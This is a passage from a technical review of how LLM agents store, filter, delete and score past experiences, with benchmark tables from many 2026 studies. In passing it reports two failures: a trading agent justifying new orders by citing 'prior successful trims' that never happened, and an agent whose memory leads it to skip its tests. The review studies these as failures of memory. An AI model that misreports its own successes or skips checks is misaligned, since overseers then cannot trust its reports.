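| Agent | Helpful: warm-up | Helpful: afterwards | Interfering: warm-up | Interfering: afterwards |
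|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | +6.0 | −5.3 | +20.0 | −14.9 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | −0.4 | +5.0 | +17.2 | −10.2 |
| Clin | +5.6 | −2.4 | +16.8 | −9.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −7.2 |
| SimpleMem | −0.4 | +1.8 | +11.6 | −5.8 |
| MemRL | +3.6 | −2.8 | +8.0 | −2.6 |
| AutoSkill | +6.8 | −0.1 | +7.2 | −0.5 |
| SkillClaw | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −3.5 |

Six of the eight agents stayed above their starting score on average, even under interfering histories. BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves the most similar past trajectories, gained 20 points in the warm-up and then lost 15, ending 5 points above its score with no memory.

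The table also gives a reason for caution in comparing the two kinds of history. Both began with five helpful tasks, yet the same agent gained 6 points from them in one set of sequences and 20 in the other. The probes in the two sets must have differed in how much memory helped on them. Some of the steeper decline under interference therefore occurred because the agents had a larger gain to lose.

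A better probe score did not guarantee a better overall score. With both helpful and interfering histories, four of the eight agents averaged lower across all the coding tasks in the sequence than DeepSeek-V4-Flash without memory. History had much less effect on tool-use tasks, where probe scores stayed within about five points of the warm-up level. On those tasks, interfering histories were mostly no worse than helpful ones for three agents.

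### Recent experience against early experience

Yang and colleagues then tested whether early harm lasts. An agent attempted the same probe three times, with a block of five other tasks between attempts. Each block was either entirely helpful or entirely interfering, and they ran the same probe with all four combinations of blocks.

Recent experience affected the agents more than earlier experience did. Seven of the eight agents recovered at the next probe when a helpful block followed an interfering one, and five of the eight lost part of their gains when the order was reversed. Four agents improved after an interfering block, but BGE-M3 RAG fell by 14.7 points.

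The recoveries are evidence against the idea that a bad start permanently determines an agent's behaviour. But the agents recovered because the researchers gave them five tasks chosen to help. An agent in ordinary use isn't given such tasks, and its memory may lead it to avoid the experience it needs, as with the Redis agent that skips its tests. The histories were also short, so memory had little time to fill with records that repeated the same mistake. An agent that follows its latest experience this closely is also unstable in its own way, because its skill at a task depends on which tasks it did most recently.

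One remedy is to filter memories just before the agent uses them. In Selective Experience Use, also by Yang and colleagues, a model compares the retrieved records with the current task and keeps, condenses or omits them. The stored records do not change, so a bad decision affects only that task. The method adds a model call to each task.

The researchers tested this with three agents, on both kinds of task and both kinds of history. Forgetting fell in all 12 cases. On coding tasks with interfering histories, it fell by 16.8 points for HippoRAG-v2 and 13.1 for Agent Workflow Memory, while on tool-use tasks it fell by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Forward transfer rose in 10 of the 12 cases, which is better evidence than the drop in forgetting, because an agent that ignored its memory completely would also show little forgetting. For AutoSkill, which already selected its memories, the change lowered the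 average score over all coding tasks by 2.2 points with helpful histories and 3.3 with interfering ones.

### Order can change which method wins

If order affects some methods more than others, a comparison made in only one order may rank the wrong method first. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* by having agents in a simulated market learn from the same five trading episodes in the original order, in reverse and in a third order.

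A different method won in each of the three task orders. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a document of instructions, won in the original order, finishing 5.6 points ahead of the memory-free agent, but fell 3.9 points behind it in reverse. SkillBoost, which chooses among several rewrites of such a document, finished 0.2 points behind the memory-free agent in the original order but won in reverse, 5.9 points ahead. Consolidated Memory, which activates a rule only after two episodes support it, won in the third order. Lin and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed, so it is unknown how much changing the seed alone would have affected the results.

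They also froze one SkillBoost memory and ran it 50 times on each of two test episodes. On an episode like those it had learned from, it beat the memory-free agent in 43 of the 50 runs, by 0.8 points on average. On an episode with changed conditions, it did worse than the memory-free agent in 48 of the 50 runs, by 1.9 points on average. Its results varied less on the second episode than on the first, so the harm was quite consistent.

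A pilot study by Yang and colleagues found similar reversals. Four agents worked through the same 50 tasks in two orders, and one of them, Clin, ranked first in average performance in one order and last in the other.

Task order made little difference in one test of a more selective method. In *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026), a small trained model adds, edits and deletes an agent's stored skills, guided by a running record of the agent's behaviour. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success on 120 simulated household tasks ranged from 54.2 to 57.5 per cent over six task orders, a difference of four tasks. Each order has only one score, and an agent with no memory could easily vary by as much from run to run. The result is good evidence against a large effect of order on this agent, but it covers only one small model on one benchmark.

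### When memory makes an agent steadier

Lin and colleagues also found evidence that memory can steady an agent. In one test, an agent learned from two episodes of one type of market and then three of other types. They tested it on the same unseen episode before and after those three. The memory-free agent carried nothing over, so any change in its score came from chance. Its average loss, counting rises as zero, was 0.93 points. Eight of the nine memory methods lost less, between 0.24 and 0.72 points. In the worst tenth of cases, the memory-free agent lost 7.5 points on average, and the same eight methods lost between 2.0 and 5.8. The ninth method, SkillOpt, lost more than the memory-free agent on both measures.

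The simplest method, which copied recent trading records into the context window, had the smallest average loss. In one log from this method, the agent's record made it more consistent, but only by leading it to repeat successes that had never happened. The agent held 20 shares in a rising market, and through five episodes it kept placing orders to sell five of them because the price looked high. None of the orders went through, so the small profit in each episode came entirely from the shares it had failed to sell. By the third episode, it was citing "prior successful trims" to justify new orders.

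Some systems reuse the recorded actions themselves. *Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that operate phone apps by reading the screen. A planning model breaks a job into small steps, each with a starting condition and a goal. When both closely match a stored step, the software replays the recorded actions instead of having the model work them out again. The paper reports average gains of 18.0 per cent in success rate and 33.9 per cent in what it calls execution stability, across several models on a set of Android tasks.

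Replay should make an agent more repeatable almost by definition, because it removes the model's random choices from that part of the work. It could also lock the agent into a poor sequence, and the system has two defences against this. It occasionally ignores the stored actions and lets the model try afresh, replacing the old sequence if the new one succeeds in fewer actions. It also ranks memories by a survival value and prunes those that score lowest:

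$$S=\bigl[\ln(1+n)+v_{\text{new}}\bigr]\cdot D\cdot\frac{1}{1+\gamma K}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has reused the memory, $v_{\text{new}}$ is a bonus for recent memories, $D$ shrinks as a memory sits unused, $K$ counts failed checks and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for them. The logarithm limits the advantage of frequent use, but an early memory can still build up a lead. The replacement rule also favours short sequences, so it would not replace a shorter method with a longer one that works more often. The longer method could take over only after failures removed the shorter one.

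These results are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues. Replay and the trading test involve one agent returning to similar work with its existing memory, while the Salesforce runs compare agents that built separate memories from the same tasks. Each agent can become steadier even as the agents come to differ more from one another, as with methods A and B earlier.

The benefit of memory also depends on the kind of task. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a memory to a small helper model that guesses what will happen next while the main agent is busy. The software starts work in advance based on the guess and discards it unless the guess is exactly right. On simulated household tasks, where the same short sequences recur, memory raised the share of correct guesses from 16.3 to 40.0 per cent. On WebArena's more varied tasks, the best version raised it only from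 19.8 to 23.7 per cent.

Repeating similar tasks does not guarantee a benefit from memory. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, ReasoningBank made a small model less successful on similar household tasks. The helper model's wrong guesses never changed what the main agent did, so they could not produce misleading trajectories for the helper to learn from later. Agents with memory usually lack this advantage. In the Haversine case, the agent acted on its own lesson, and each answer that happened to be right reinforced that lesson.

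## Choosing which experiences to store and which to delete

The haversine workaround spread because the software stored an attempt that later tasks should not have copied. A builder can filter out such attempts before they enter memory, delete them once they cause trouble, or give the agent a few checked examples and never store anything new. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these policies with storing everything. Some figures differ between the first version, released in 2025, and the revised one, released at the ACL conference in July 2026.

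### Storing everything, selectively or not at all

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, another plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and the third sorts network traffic into 34 categories, nearly all of them types of attack. Each record in memory holds a task and the agent's output for it. For each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar records, depending on the agent, and shows them to the model as worked examples.

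For each kind of task, every policy started with the same correct records. The filtering policies used different judges to decide whether to add a new attempt to those records. The coarse judge was a language model that decided whether the attempt had succeeded, but had no access to the right answer. Xiong and colleagues also trained a judge on 300 marked examples for each kind of task. Their strict judge compared the output with the right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the published success rates in per cent, which Ida (2026) reproduces in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group.

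| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Everything | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| What GPT-4o-mini approved | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| What GPT-4.1-mini approved | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| What the trained judge approved | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
| What the strict judge approved | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

Storing everything was the worst policy in all three cases. The policies ranked in the same order in the 2025 version, where the medical agent scored 13.0 per cent when it stored everything, 16.9 with fixed memory, 31.4 with a coarse filter and 38.9 with the strict one.

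A coarse filter helped the medical agent a great deal, but the driving agent scored 3.2 points below fixed memory with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On intrusion, the newer GPT-4.1-mini was the worse judge and left the agent below fixed memory, so a more capable model won't necessarily make a better filter. Training the judge solved the problem in all three cases, although Ida doubts that 300 marked examples are easy to collect where right answers are hard to define.

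A judge's wrong approvals do the most damage when the agent often fails. Suppose an agent is right on 40 per cent of its tasks and the judge approves 90 per cent of the right answers. If the judge also approves half of the wrong answers, 45 per cent of the new records are wrong, compared with 14 per cent if it approves only a tenth of the wrong answers.

The published version also includes an artificial task in which the agent predicts the output of a hidden linear function, so the error in every record is known exactly. A prediction counts as a success if its error is at most 1. With fixed memory, the agent succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time. Filters that admitted records with errors of up to 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 gave success rates of 63.2, 65.8 and 67.4 per cent, respectively. Only the filter with a limit of 1.0 beat fixed memory, at 71.0 per cent.

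### Why agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong and colleagues trace these results to *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. To measure this, they calculated both similarities for each task and correlated them. For medical questions, they compared the wording using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared the agent's code with the stored code using a plagiarism detector. For driving, they compared the planned path $\mathbf{v}_1$ with the stored path $\mathbf{v}_2$ using

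$$\text{output similarity}=\exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_2\rVert^2\right)$$

Identical paths score 1, and paths at a distance of 1 score 0.37. The correlation was weak only with fixed memory. That memory rarely held a close match, so the agent had to rely more on its own reasoning.

A correlation doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues found better evidence by adding random errors to the driving agent's starting records and not letting it store anything new. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, although the tasks and the model had not changed.

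Experience-following can make an agent steadier while also passing on its mistakes. In a simple model of the driving agent, its plans miss the right path by about 1 metre when it has no memory, in a different direction each time. With a record to follow, it adds only 0.5 metres of fresh error but inherits 90 per cent of the record's error:

$$e_{\text{new}}=0.9\,e_{\text{record}}+\varepsilon$$

Repeated attempts from one record now vary half as much as before. But if the agent stores each plan and follows it on the next task, it becomes less accurate because new errors build up. Even starting from a perfect record, the typical error exceeds 1 metre by the seventh plan and levels off at about 1.15 metres. A good filter stops this buildup by rejecting plans that have strayed too far.

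Xiong and colleagues call this build-up *error propagation*. To measure how much it hurt the driving agent's performance, they ran each storage policy alongside a copy that retrieved the same records, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The copy did better from the start, and its lead kept growing under the store-everything and coarse policies as mistakes led to more mistakes. With correct paths in the records, these two policies also performed about equally well, which suggests that storing everything did harm because it let in errors, and that the number of records mattered little.

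With the strict judge, the agent gradually caught up with its error-free copy and overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. Ida suggests this was possible because the "correct" path was a human driver's, which is not always the best. But the score also measures distance from the human path, so the agent's own records may just have been better examples for other tasks. On the artificial task, where the right answer is exact, the agent never overtook the error-free copy.

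A judge can also pass its preferences on to the agent. The correlation between input and output similarity was higher with model judges, and Ida wonders whether the judge approves outputs it prefers, the agent imitates them, and the judge then approves the imitations. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested a similar idea with a judge that preferred long answers. For each task, the judge picked one of four candidate answers to store, and a second agent retrieved the stored answers. The stored answers changed the length of the second agent's answers when it ran on an older DeepSeek chat model, but had no measurable effect when it ran on DeepSeek V4-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

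The lack of effect on newer models is weak evidence that they resist such bias. Liu used only six test tasks and ran Claude only once. The models also generated text at temperature 0, which removes most random variation, so the four candidates may have been nearly identical, leaving the judge little to choose between.

### Deleting by use and by result

Deletion can draw on evidence that did not exist when the record entered memory, namely how the agent did on later tasks when it used that record. Xiong and colleagues call these later results free quality labels. They tested two rules. Let $f_t(i)$ be the number of times the software has retrieved record $i$ by time $t$. Deletion by use removes a record if

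$$f_t(i)-f_{t'}(i)\le\alpha$$

where $t'$ is an earlier time. For the medical agent, $\alpha$ was 0 and the period was 200 tasks, so the rule removed every record that the agent had not retrieved during those tasks. Deletion by result removes a record if

$$f_t(i)\ge n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{f_t(i)}\sum_{m=1}^{f_t(i)}\Phi(q_m,e_m)\le\beta$$

Here $q_m$ is a later task on which the agent used the record, $e_m$ is the agent's output on that task, and $\Phi$ is the judge's score for that output. The minimum number of uses before deletion, $n$, was five, so that one or two unlucky results would not delete a record. The threshold $\beta$ was 0.7 for the medical agent with the strict judge.

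The table gives percentage success rates from the 2025 version. The same judge decided what to store and what to delete. The last column is for an agent that deleted any record that failed either rule.

| Agent and judge | No deletion | By use | By result | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, strict | 38.9 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| Driving, strict | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| Intrusion, strict | 63.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 63.5 |
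| Medical, coarse | 31.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 | 29.5 |
| Driving, coarse | 37.0 | 36.4 | 34.0 | 35.6 |
| Intrusion, coarse | 60.7 | 59.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |

Deletion by use mainly saves space. With the strict judge, it cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 and the intrusion agent's from 860 to 148, and neither agent lost more than 1.5 points. Deletion by result removed fewer records but raised success for all three agents with the strict judge. With the coarse judge, the intrusion agent lost 7.6 points under deletion by result. It ended with 1,115 records, slightly more than the 1,083 it had without deletion, so a shortage of records cannot explain the loss.

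A short calculation shows how an unreliable judge can cause an agent to delete more good records and fewer bad ones. The intrusion agent's threshold was 0.5, so the agent deletes a record if the judge counts at most two of its first five uses as successes. With an accurate judge, a good record that leads to the right answer 70 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance of deletion at that point. If the judge gets a quarter of all results wrong, that chance rises to 32 per cent. The chance of deleting a bad record, one that leads to the right answer only 30 per cent of the time, falls from 84 to 68 per cent.

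In the published version, the intrusion agent's scores with the strict judge were about 22 points higher than in 2025, but deletion by result still raised them by nearly the same amount as before, from 85.4 to 89.6 per cent. Deletion by use lowered them by 4.6 points. On the artificial task, both rules lowered the score. Differences of a point or two between rules are too small to rank them, because agents with memory can vary so much from run to run.

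Xiong and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group after another, to imitate a change in the kind of work. The agents succeeded about as often as they did without the change. On the tasks involving medical records, deleting a stored experience when either rule applied worked better than deleting by result alone, probably because experiences from an earlier kind of work stop being retrieved and so never accumulate the bad results that would get them deleted.

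An unused record may become useful again. *Closing the Feedback Loop*, a paper from Amazon on agents in changing conditions, describes the retention-forgetting dilemma, in which an agent that keeps everything fills its context with contradictory advice, while one that discards failures loses lessons it will need if old conditions return. Moving unused records to an archive outside the searchable memory would save the agent from searching them and still let a builder restore them.

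### Correct records that do not help

A correct record can still be a poor example for a new task. Suppose a stored question asks how many patients received a certain drug, and a new one asks how many received it for the first time. The software retrieves the record because the wording is almost the same, but the stored code counts every patient who received the drug, so reusing it would give the wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues call this *misaligned experience replay*. An admission filter can't catch it, because the stored output was right for its own task.

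The researchers found the retrieved record that each output most resembled, then compared the records that deletion by result later removed with those it kept. Both groups were about equally similar to the new tasks, but the agent's outputs resembled the removed records much less than the kept ones. This shows that the agent got little guidance from the removed records and had to work out the answer itself. It is weaker evidence that those records misled the agent, since the agent would have to follow a misleading record to be harmed by it.

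Deleting such records does seem to help, though. On driving tasks, an agent that combined the strict judge with deletion overtook its error-free copy after about 1,000 tasks, half as many as it took without deletion. Ida objects that the study doesn't show whether the records were bad or were just retrieved for the wrong tasks. If retrieval is at fault, deletion discards records that might be useful on other tasks, and the right fix would be to improve the search.

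### Stronger models and failed attempts

Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Xiong and colleagues repeated some driving experiments with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same pattern. In the 2025 version, however, these repeats covered only fixed memory and the strict judge, with and without deletion, so they did not test whether storing everything hurts a stronger model. Few builders can match the strict judge, which compares results with the right answer. Xiong and colleagues confirm in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that they used no human annotators, and a real reviewer would make mistakes that this comparison avoids.

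*Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) supports the case for filtering. In its experiments, storing lessons only from successful attempts often worked better than storing lessons from all attempts. Its system also deletes records based on their average result.

Storing everything did no harm in a test with a stronger model. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave GPT-5-mini simulated household tasks. Over two runs of 100 tasks, the model solved an average of 86 without memory, 97.5 when it stored everything, and 96 when it kept only the 50 newest records. It also solved 97.5 when a rule scored records on features such as success, age and redundancy and kept the best 50. Capping the memory saved space, but the choice of what to delete made no clear difference to how many tasks the model solved.

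Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task after every real record, so three-quarters of the memory was junk. The agent still solved 95 of 100 tasks when it stored everything, against 88 without memory. A scoring rule with tuned weights solved 97, which is too close to 95 to count as a difference in success. The junk did affect the quality of retrieval. The share of retrieved records that were both successful and relevant fell from 20.2 to 12.4 per cent when the agent stored everything, and from 15.8 to 3.8 per cent when it kept the newest 50. With the tuned rule it hardly changed, from 16.9 to 16.6 per cent.

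The failed records described the same task the agent was working on, so they looked like excellent matches. Storing everything gave the highest average similarity between tasks and retrieved records, but most of those records were useless. A builder who monitors only similarity would miss this. However, Reddy's test favours the scoring rule, because the rule includes success as a feature and all the useless records were failures.

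Wang and colleagues also found that an agent can benefit from storing every experience. In tests of three recent open models on three benchmarks, storing every trajectory with its outcome beat having no memory in all nine combinations, by 4.7 to 23.3 points. Llama-4-Scout's score on simulated science tasks rose from 9.4 to 20.0 per cent, even though with scores that low it must have stored many failures.

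These results fit with those of Xiong and colleagues better than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues compared storing everything with a fixed set of correct records, while Reddy compared it with no memory at all, as did Wang and colleagues. Storing everything can work better than having no memory and still work worse than storing a few good examples. Reddy's agent also failed so rarely that its memory contained almost no bad records, even without a filter.

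Another likely reason is that Reddy and Wang et al. stored the outcome with each attempt, so the model had a record of which ones had failed. Xiong et al. gave their agents past outputs as examples to follow. None of these studies tested the same records with and without their outcomes, so they don't show how much including the outcome matters.

Models also differ in how readily they follow what they retrieve. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2026) introduces a measure of this called suggestibility, and reports that the benefit of stored critiques varies widely between models and subjects. Reasoning models given critiques wrote up to 85.4 per cent less text while thinking, because they used the critiques in place of their own reasoning. That saves money when the critique is right, but it leaves the model with less reasoning to catch a mistake.

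### Filters that keep more than a yes or no

A filter loses useful information if it discards its assessment of a record after deciding whether to keep it. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the judge's reward, confidence and label with every record, along with the time of the check, and uses them again when it retrieves, merges or archives records. It also scores failed attempts separately for retrieval, so that they can serve as warnings without competing with successful ones as examples to copy.

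A filter for facts from conversations has to test whether they are worth remembering as well as whether they are true. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) combines simple rules with one model call that estimates how useful an item will be. The type of content influenced the filter's decisions most, and a builder can often check this with little computation. The filter's F1 score was 0.583 out of 1 on a benchmark of long conversations. F1 combines the share of stored items that were worth storing with the share of worthwhile items that the filter stored, so the filter still made many wrong decisions.

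Any filter also makes the memory smaller, which can help by itself. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that old and new records compete for the limited space in the context window, so removing almost any record gives the others a better chance of retrieval. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) controls for this. Its filter admits facts according to how consistently the model supports them and lets in about 60 per cent of candidates, so the experiments compare it with a filter that admits 60 per cent at random. If a filter performs no better than random selection at the same rate, its method of choosing facts adds no benefit.

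## Scoring memories by whether they led to success

Deletion by result uses later outcomes to decide whether a record stays in memory. The same outcomes can also determine how high a record ranks in each search. A record's outcome score rises when tasks go well after the agent has read it and falls when they go badly, so later experience can correct a score that reflects early luck. This works only if the agent sometimes retrieves low-scoring records and the reported outcomes are true.

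### How MemRL ranks and updates memories

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every record three parts. The intent is the request that started the task, stored as an embedding. The experience is a model's summary of the attempt. The utility, written $Q$, is a running estimate of how well tasks go when the agent uses the record.

When a new task arrives, the software looks for stored intents that resemble the request and keeps the closest five or ten that pass a similarity threshold. If none passes, the model works without memory. The software then ranks the candidates by

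$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}}+\lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

The hats mean that it first puts similarity and utility on a common scale. The experiments mostly used $\lambda=0.5$, which gives them equal weight, and the model read the top three or five records. Once the task is over, the software receives a reward $r$ and updates every record that the model read:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+a\,(r-Q_{\text{old}})$$

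With $a=0.3$, the value used in the experiments, a record with a $Q$ of 0.5 moves to 0.65 after a success ($r=1$) and to 0.35 after a failure ($r=0$). A model then summarises the new attempt, which enters the bank with a $Q$ of 0.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, on tasks the agents had not seen while building their memories. The memories did not change during these tests.

| Task and model | No memory | Similarity only | MemRL |
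|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (GPT-4o) | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Operating-system commands (GPT-4o-mini) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| Database commands (GPT-4o-mini) | 84.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| Household tasks (GPT-5-mini) | 83.6 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Average | 70.9 | 76.5 | 79.4 |

Ordinary retrieval by similarity, without any scoring, accounted for about two-thirds of the average gain. The rest reflects a small number of tasks. MemRL's lead of 2.9 points on household tasks amounts to four tasks out of 140, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

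The gains were larger on tasks that the agent repeated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 35.7 per cent correctly without memory and 57.0 per cent on its tenth pass through the same questions, with feedback after each pass. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the agent memorising solutions, because the questions have little in common. A version that could use only its earlier experience of the question it was answering did equally well.

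In *MemQ*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026) retested MemRL on five benchmarks, four of which were not in the original study. Some of them had also worked on MemRL, so the test was not independent. On held-out tasks, MemRL averaged 53.2 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for the agent without memory. On data-science tasks, it scored slightly lower than that agent, at 42.5 per cent against 44.0. MemRL's results also varied more from run to run on four of the five benchmarks and less on the fifth. On those four, the difference in spread was about half a point, which is too small to establish from a few runs. Still, nothing in these results suggests that outcome scores alone make separate copies of an agent more alike.

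### What the stability proof covers

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that MemRL's scores are stable. It starts with one memory used on one kind of task, where the expected reward never changes. Each use shrinks the expected error in the score by a factor of $1-a$, so after many uses the score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Its variance also has a limit:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)\le\frac{a}{2-a}\operatorname{Var}(r)$$

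The limit stays above zero because the update always gives the latest result the same weight. Suppose $a=0.1$ and the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time when it uses one memory and 60 per cent of the time when it uses another. For the first memory, the variance of the reward is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the limit is 0.011 and the standard deviation of the score is about 10 percentage points. For the second, the standard deviation is about 11 points. If both scores follow a bell curve, the worse memory has the higher score about a quarter of the time, however long the agent has been running. With MemRL's setting of $a=0.3$, the standard deviations are about 19 and 21 points, and the ranking is wrong more than a third of the time.

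A score can therefore be stable in the proof's sense but still be unreliable for picking the better of two similar memories. It is much more reliable for separating good memories from useless ones.

The proof also assumes that the mix of tasks, the model and the standard for judging success don't change. In ordinary use, an agent meets new kinds of work, and its provider may update the model. If the judge counts wrong answers as successes, the score converges just as smoothly, but to the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false rewards can quickly entrench an error and spread it.

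The agent must also keep using each memory indefinitely, or that memory's score stops becoming more accurate. MemRL always takes the top few candidates, so it may never reuse a memory whose early uses happened to fail.

One memory usually serves many tasks, which complicates the argument. Its score is an average over the tasks for which the software retrieves it, and those tasks depend in turn on the scores. Zhang and colleagues treat ranking and scoring as alternating steps that each improve the same objective. They conclude that the system reaches a stationary point, where neither step changes anything, and that this prevents the agent from forgetting what it has learned.

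An agent can reach different stationary points depending on its history. Suppose one memory recommends method A and another recommends method B, and the software shows the model only the one with the higher score. If A starts at 0.8 and B at 0.5, the agent keeps using A and its score stays near 0.8. If A starts at 0.3 because of a few early failures and B is at 0.6, the agent keeps using B, and nothing ever raises A's score. Both outcomes are stationary, and early luck determines which one occurs. The ranking rule derived in the proof partly avoids this problem by giving every candidate some chance of selection, but the software selects only the top few.

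### How much lock-in scoring removes

In the earlier two-method example, A succeeded 80 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, and 43 per cent of agents settled on B because they repeated whatever worked first. Suppose instead that an agent tries each method once, keeps a plain average of each method's results, and always uses the method with the better average, choosing at random when the averages are equal.

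The chance that A fails its trial and B succeeds is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. These agents never try A again, because A's average is zero and B's can never fall to zero. Another 3 per cent settle on B after both methods fail at first. Some agents succeed with both methods at first but abandon A later, after a run of bad luck. Altogether, about 22 per cent of agents end up with B.

Scoring roughly halved the lock-in and raised average success from 71.4 to about 75.6 per cent. It improved consistency between agents less, since the standard deviation of their long-run success rates fell only from about 10 points to 8.

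Exploration, or sometimes choosing an option that does not currently look best, removes the rest. If the agent picks a method at random on one attempt in ten, it keeps collecting evidence about both. Every agent eventually learns that A is better and uses it 95 per cent of the time. This gives a success rate of 79 per cent, one percentage point lower than always using A.

An agent can take a long time to recover from a single failure with A. If its only trial of A failed, it needs at least two successes with A before its average passes 60 per cent. It tries A on only one attempt in 20, so two more tries take 40 attempts on average. An agent that meets this kind of task once a week would need most of a year, even if both tries succeeded.

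### Giving low-scored memories another chance

An agent that always uses the memory with the highest score corrects scores that are too high but not scores that are too low. An overrated memory's score falls as the agent uses it and fails, but an underrated memory's score doesn't change because the agent doesn't use it.

This especially affects new memories. If failures count as 0, MemRL's starting score of 0 is the lowest possible, so a new memory can outrank those with past successes only by being more similar. If failures count as −1, a starting score of 0 is neutral. Builders should therefore choose the starting score and the reward scale together.

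Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, add a bonus for memories that the software has seldom retrieved:

$$\text{bonus}=0.05\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+t)}{1+n}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of questions so far and $n$ is the number of times the software has retrieved the memory. After 100 questions, a memory it has never retrieved gets a bonus of 0.11, and one it has retrieved 20 times gets 0.02. The bonus lets rarely retrieved memories appear occasionally without outweighing similarity.

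They tested this on 1,905 questions about ten long conversations, measuring how much of the evidence needed for each answer appeared in the top five results. Scoring memories by their use in earlier answers raised this share by 0.42 points, which could easily be chance. Scoring with the bonus raised it by 1.13 points, which was statistically significant. This suggests that exploration helped, but Anand and colleagues did not directly test the 0.7-point difference between the two versions. The test also measured only whether the agent found facts, not whether it acted more consistently.

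*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Thompson sampling to rank memories. Each memory has an estimated usefulness and an uncertainty, which set the centre and width of a bell curve. For every search, the software draws a random value from each memory's curve and adds it to that memory's similarity score. A new memory has a wide curve, so its value is sometimes high enough for it to be used. As evidence accumulates, the curve narrows and the memory's rank depends more on its record. A new memory's starting estimate is based on the ten most similar memories, which is fairer than starting every memory at zero.

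On questions that require several facts, an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.8 per cent with retrieval by similarity, 50.4 per cent with MemRL's ranking and 52.4 per cent with sampling. Each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.5 points, so the advantage of sampling over MemRL's ranking is unlikely to be chance. Sampling may not account for all of the gain, because the full system also uses a different starting estimate and a different measure of success. In addition, the curves can only narrow as evidence comes in, so the agent would do little to re-explore old memories if conditions changed.

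In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) found a case where scores corrected themselves even without a guaranteed minimum of exploration. The paper defines Memory Worth as the share of a memory's uses that ended in success. In a simulation with 100 memories of known usefulness, the software drew eight for each task, and the chance of success was their average usefulness plus noise.

When the software selected memories purely at random, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness was 0.66 after 2,000 tasks and 0.89 after 10,000. By then the agent had used each memory about 800 times, far more than most agents will. When higher-scoring memories were more likely to be selected, the correlation after 10,000 tasks was almost the same, at about 0.90. The software selected overrated memories more often, so they accumulated more failures and their scores fell.

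The selection rule helps explain this result. Simsek chose memories using a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with a temperature of 3. Under the usual definition, this makes a memory with a perfect score only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of zero, so every memory kept being tried. The simulated world also never changed in this test. A mild preference for high scores seems safe under these conditions, but the test is weak evidence about an agent that always reads the three highest-scoring memories.

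### How quickly a score should change

Exploration supplies new evidence, and the update rule determines how much that evidence counts. The table compares four rules. The noise column is for a memory that leads to success 70 per cent of the time. The last column gives the number of failures it takes for a memory's score to drop from 80 per cent to below 40 per cent once the memory stops working completely.

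| Update rule | Standard deviation of the score | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, after 100 uses | 4.6 points | 101 |
| Moving average, $a=0.1$ | 10.5 points | 7 |
| Moving average, $a=0.3$ | 19.3 points | 2 |
| Best result ever seen | 0 once it has succeeded | Never |

A plain average becomes precise but slow to react, so it suits stable work. A moving average reacts quickly but is noisier. A builder can keep both and treat a large gap between them as a sign that conditions have changed.

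Simsek recommends storing successes and failures as separate counts, because a single ratio doesn't show how many uses it is based on. Eighty successes in 100 uses and eight in ten both give 80 per cent, but the standard error is 4 points in the first case and 13 in the second. With separate counts, the software can wait until a memory has been used enough times before judging it.

In another of Simsek's experiments, a memory held facts about Czechoslovakia that were correct for the first 100 tasks and wrong afterwards. Its Memory Worth fell from about 0.97 to 0.40 by around task 300 and to 0.17 by task 3,000. Because Memory Worth is a plain average, it would have fallen much more slowly for a memory with thousands of earlier successes.

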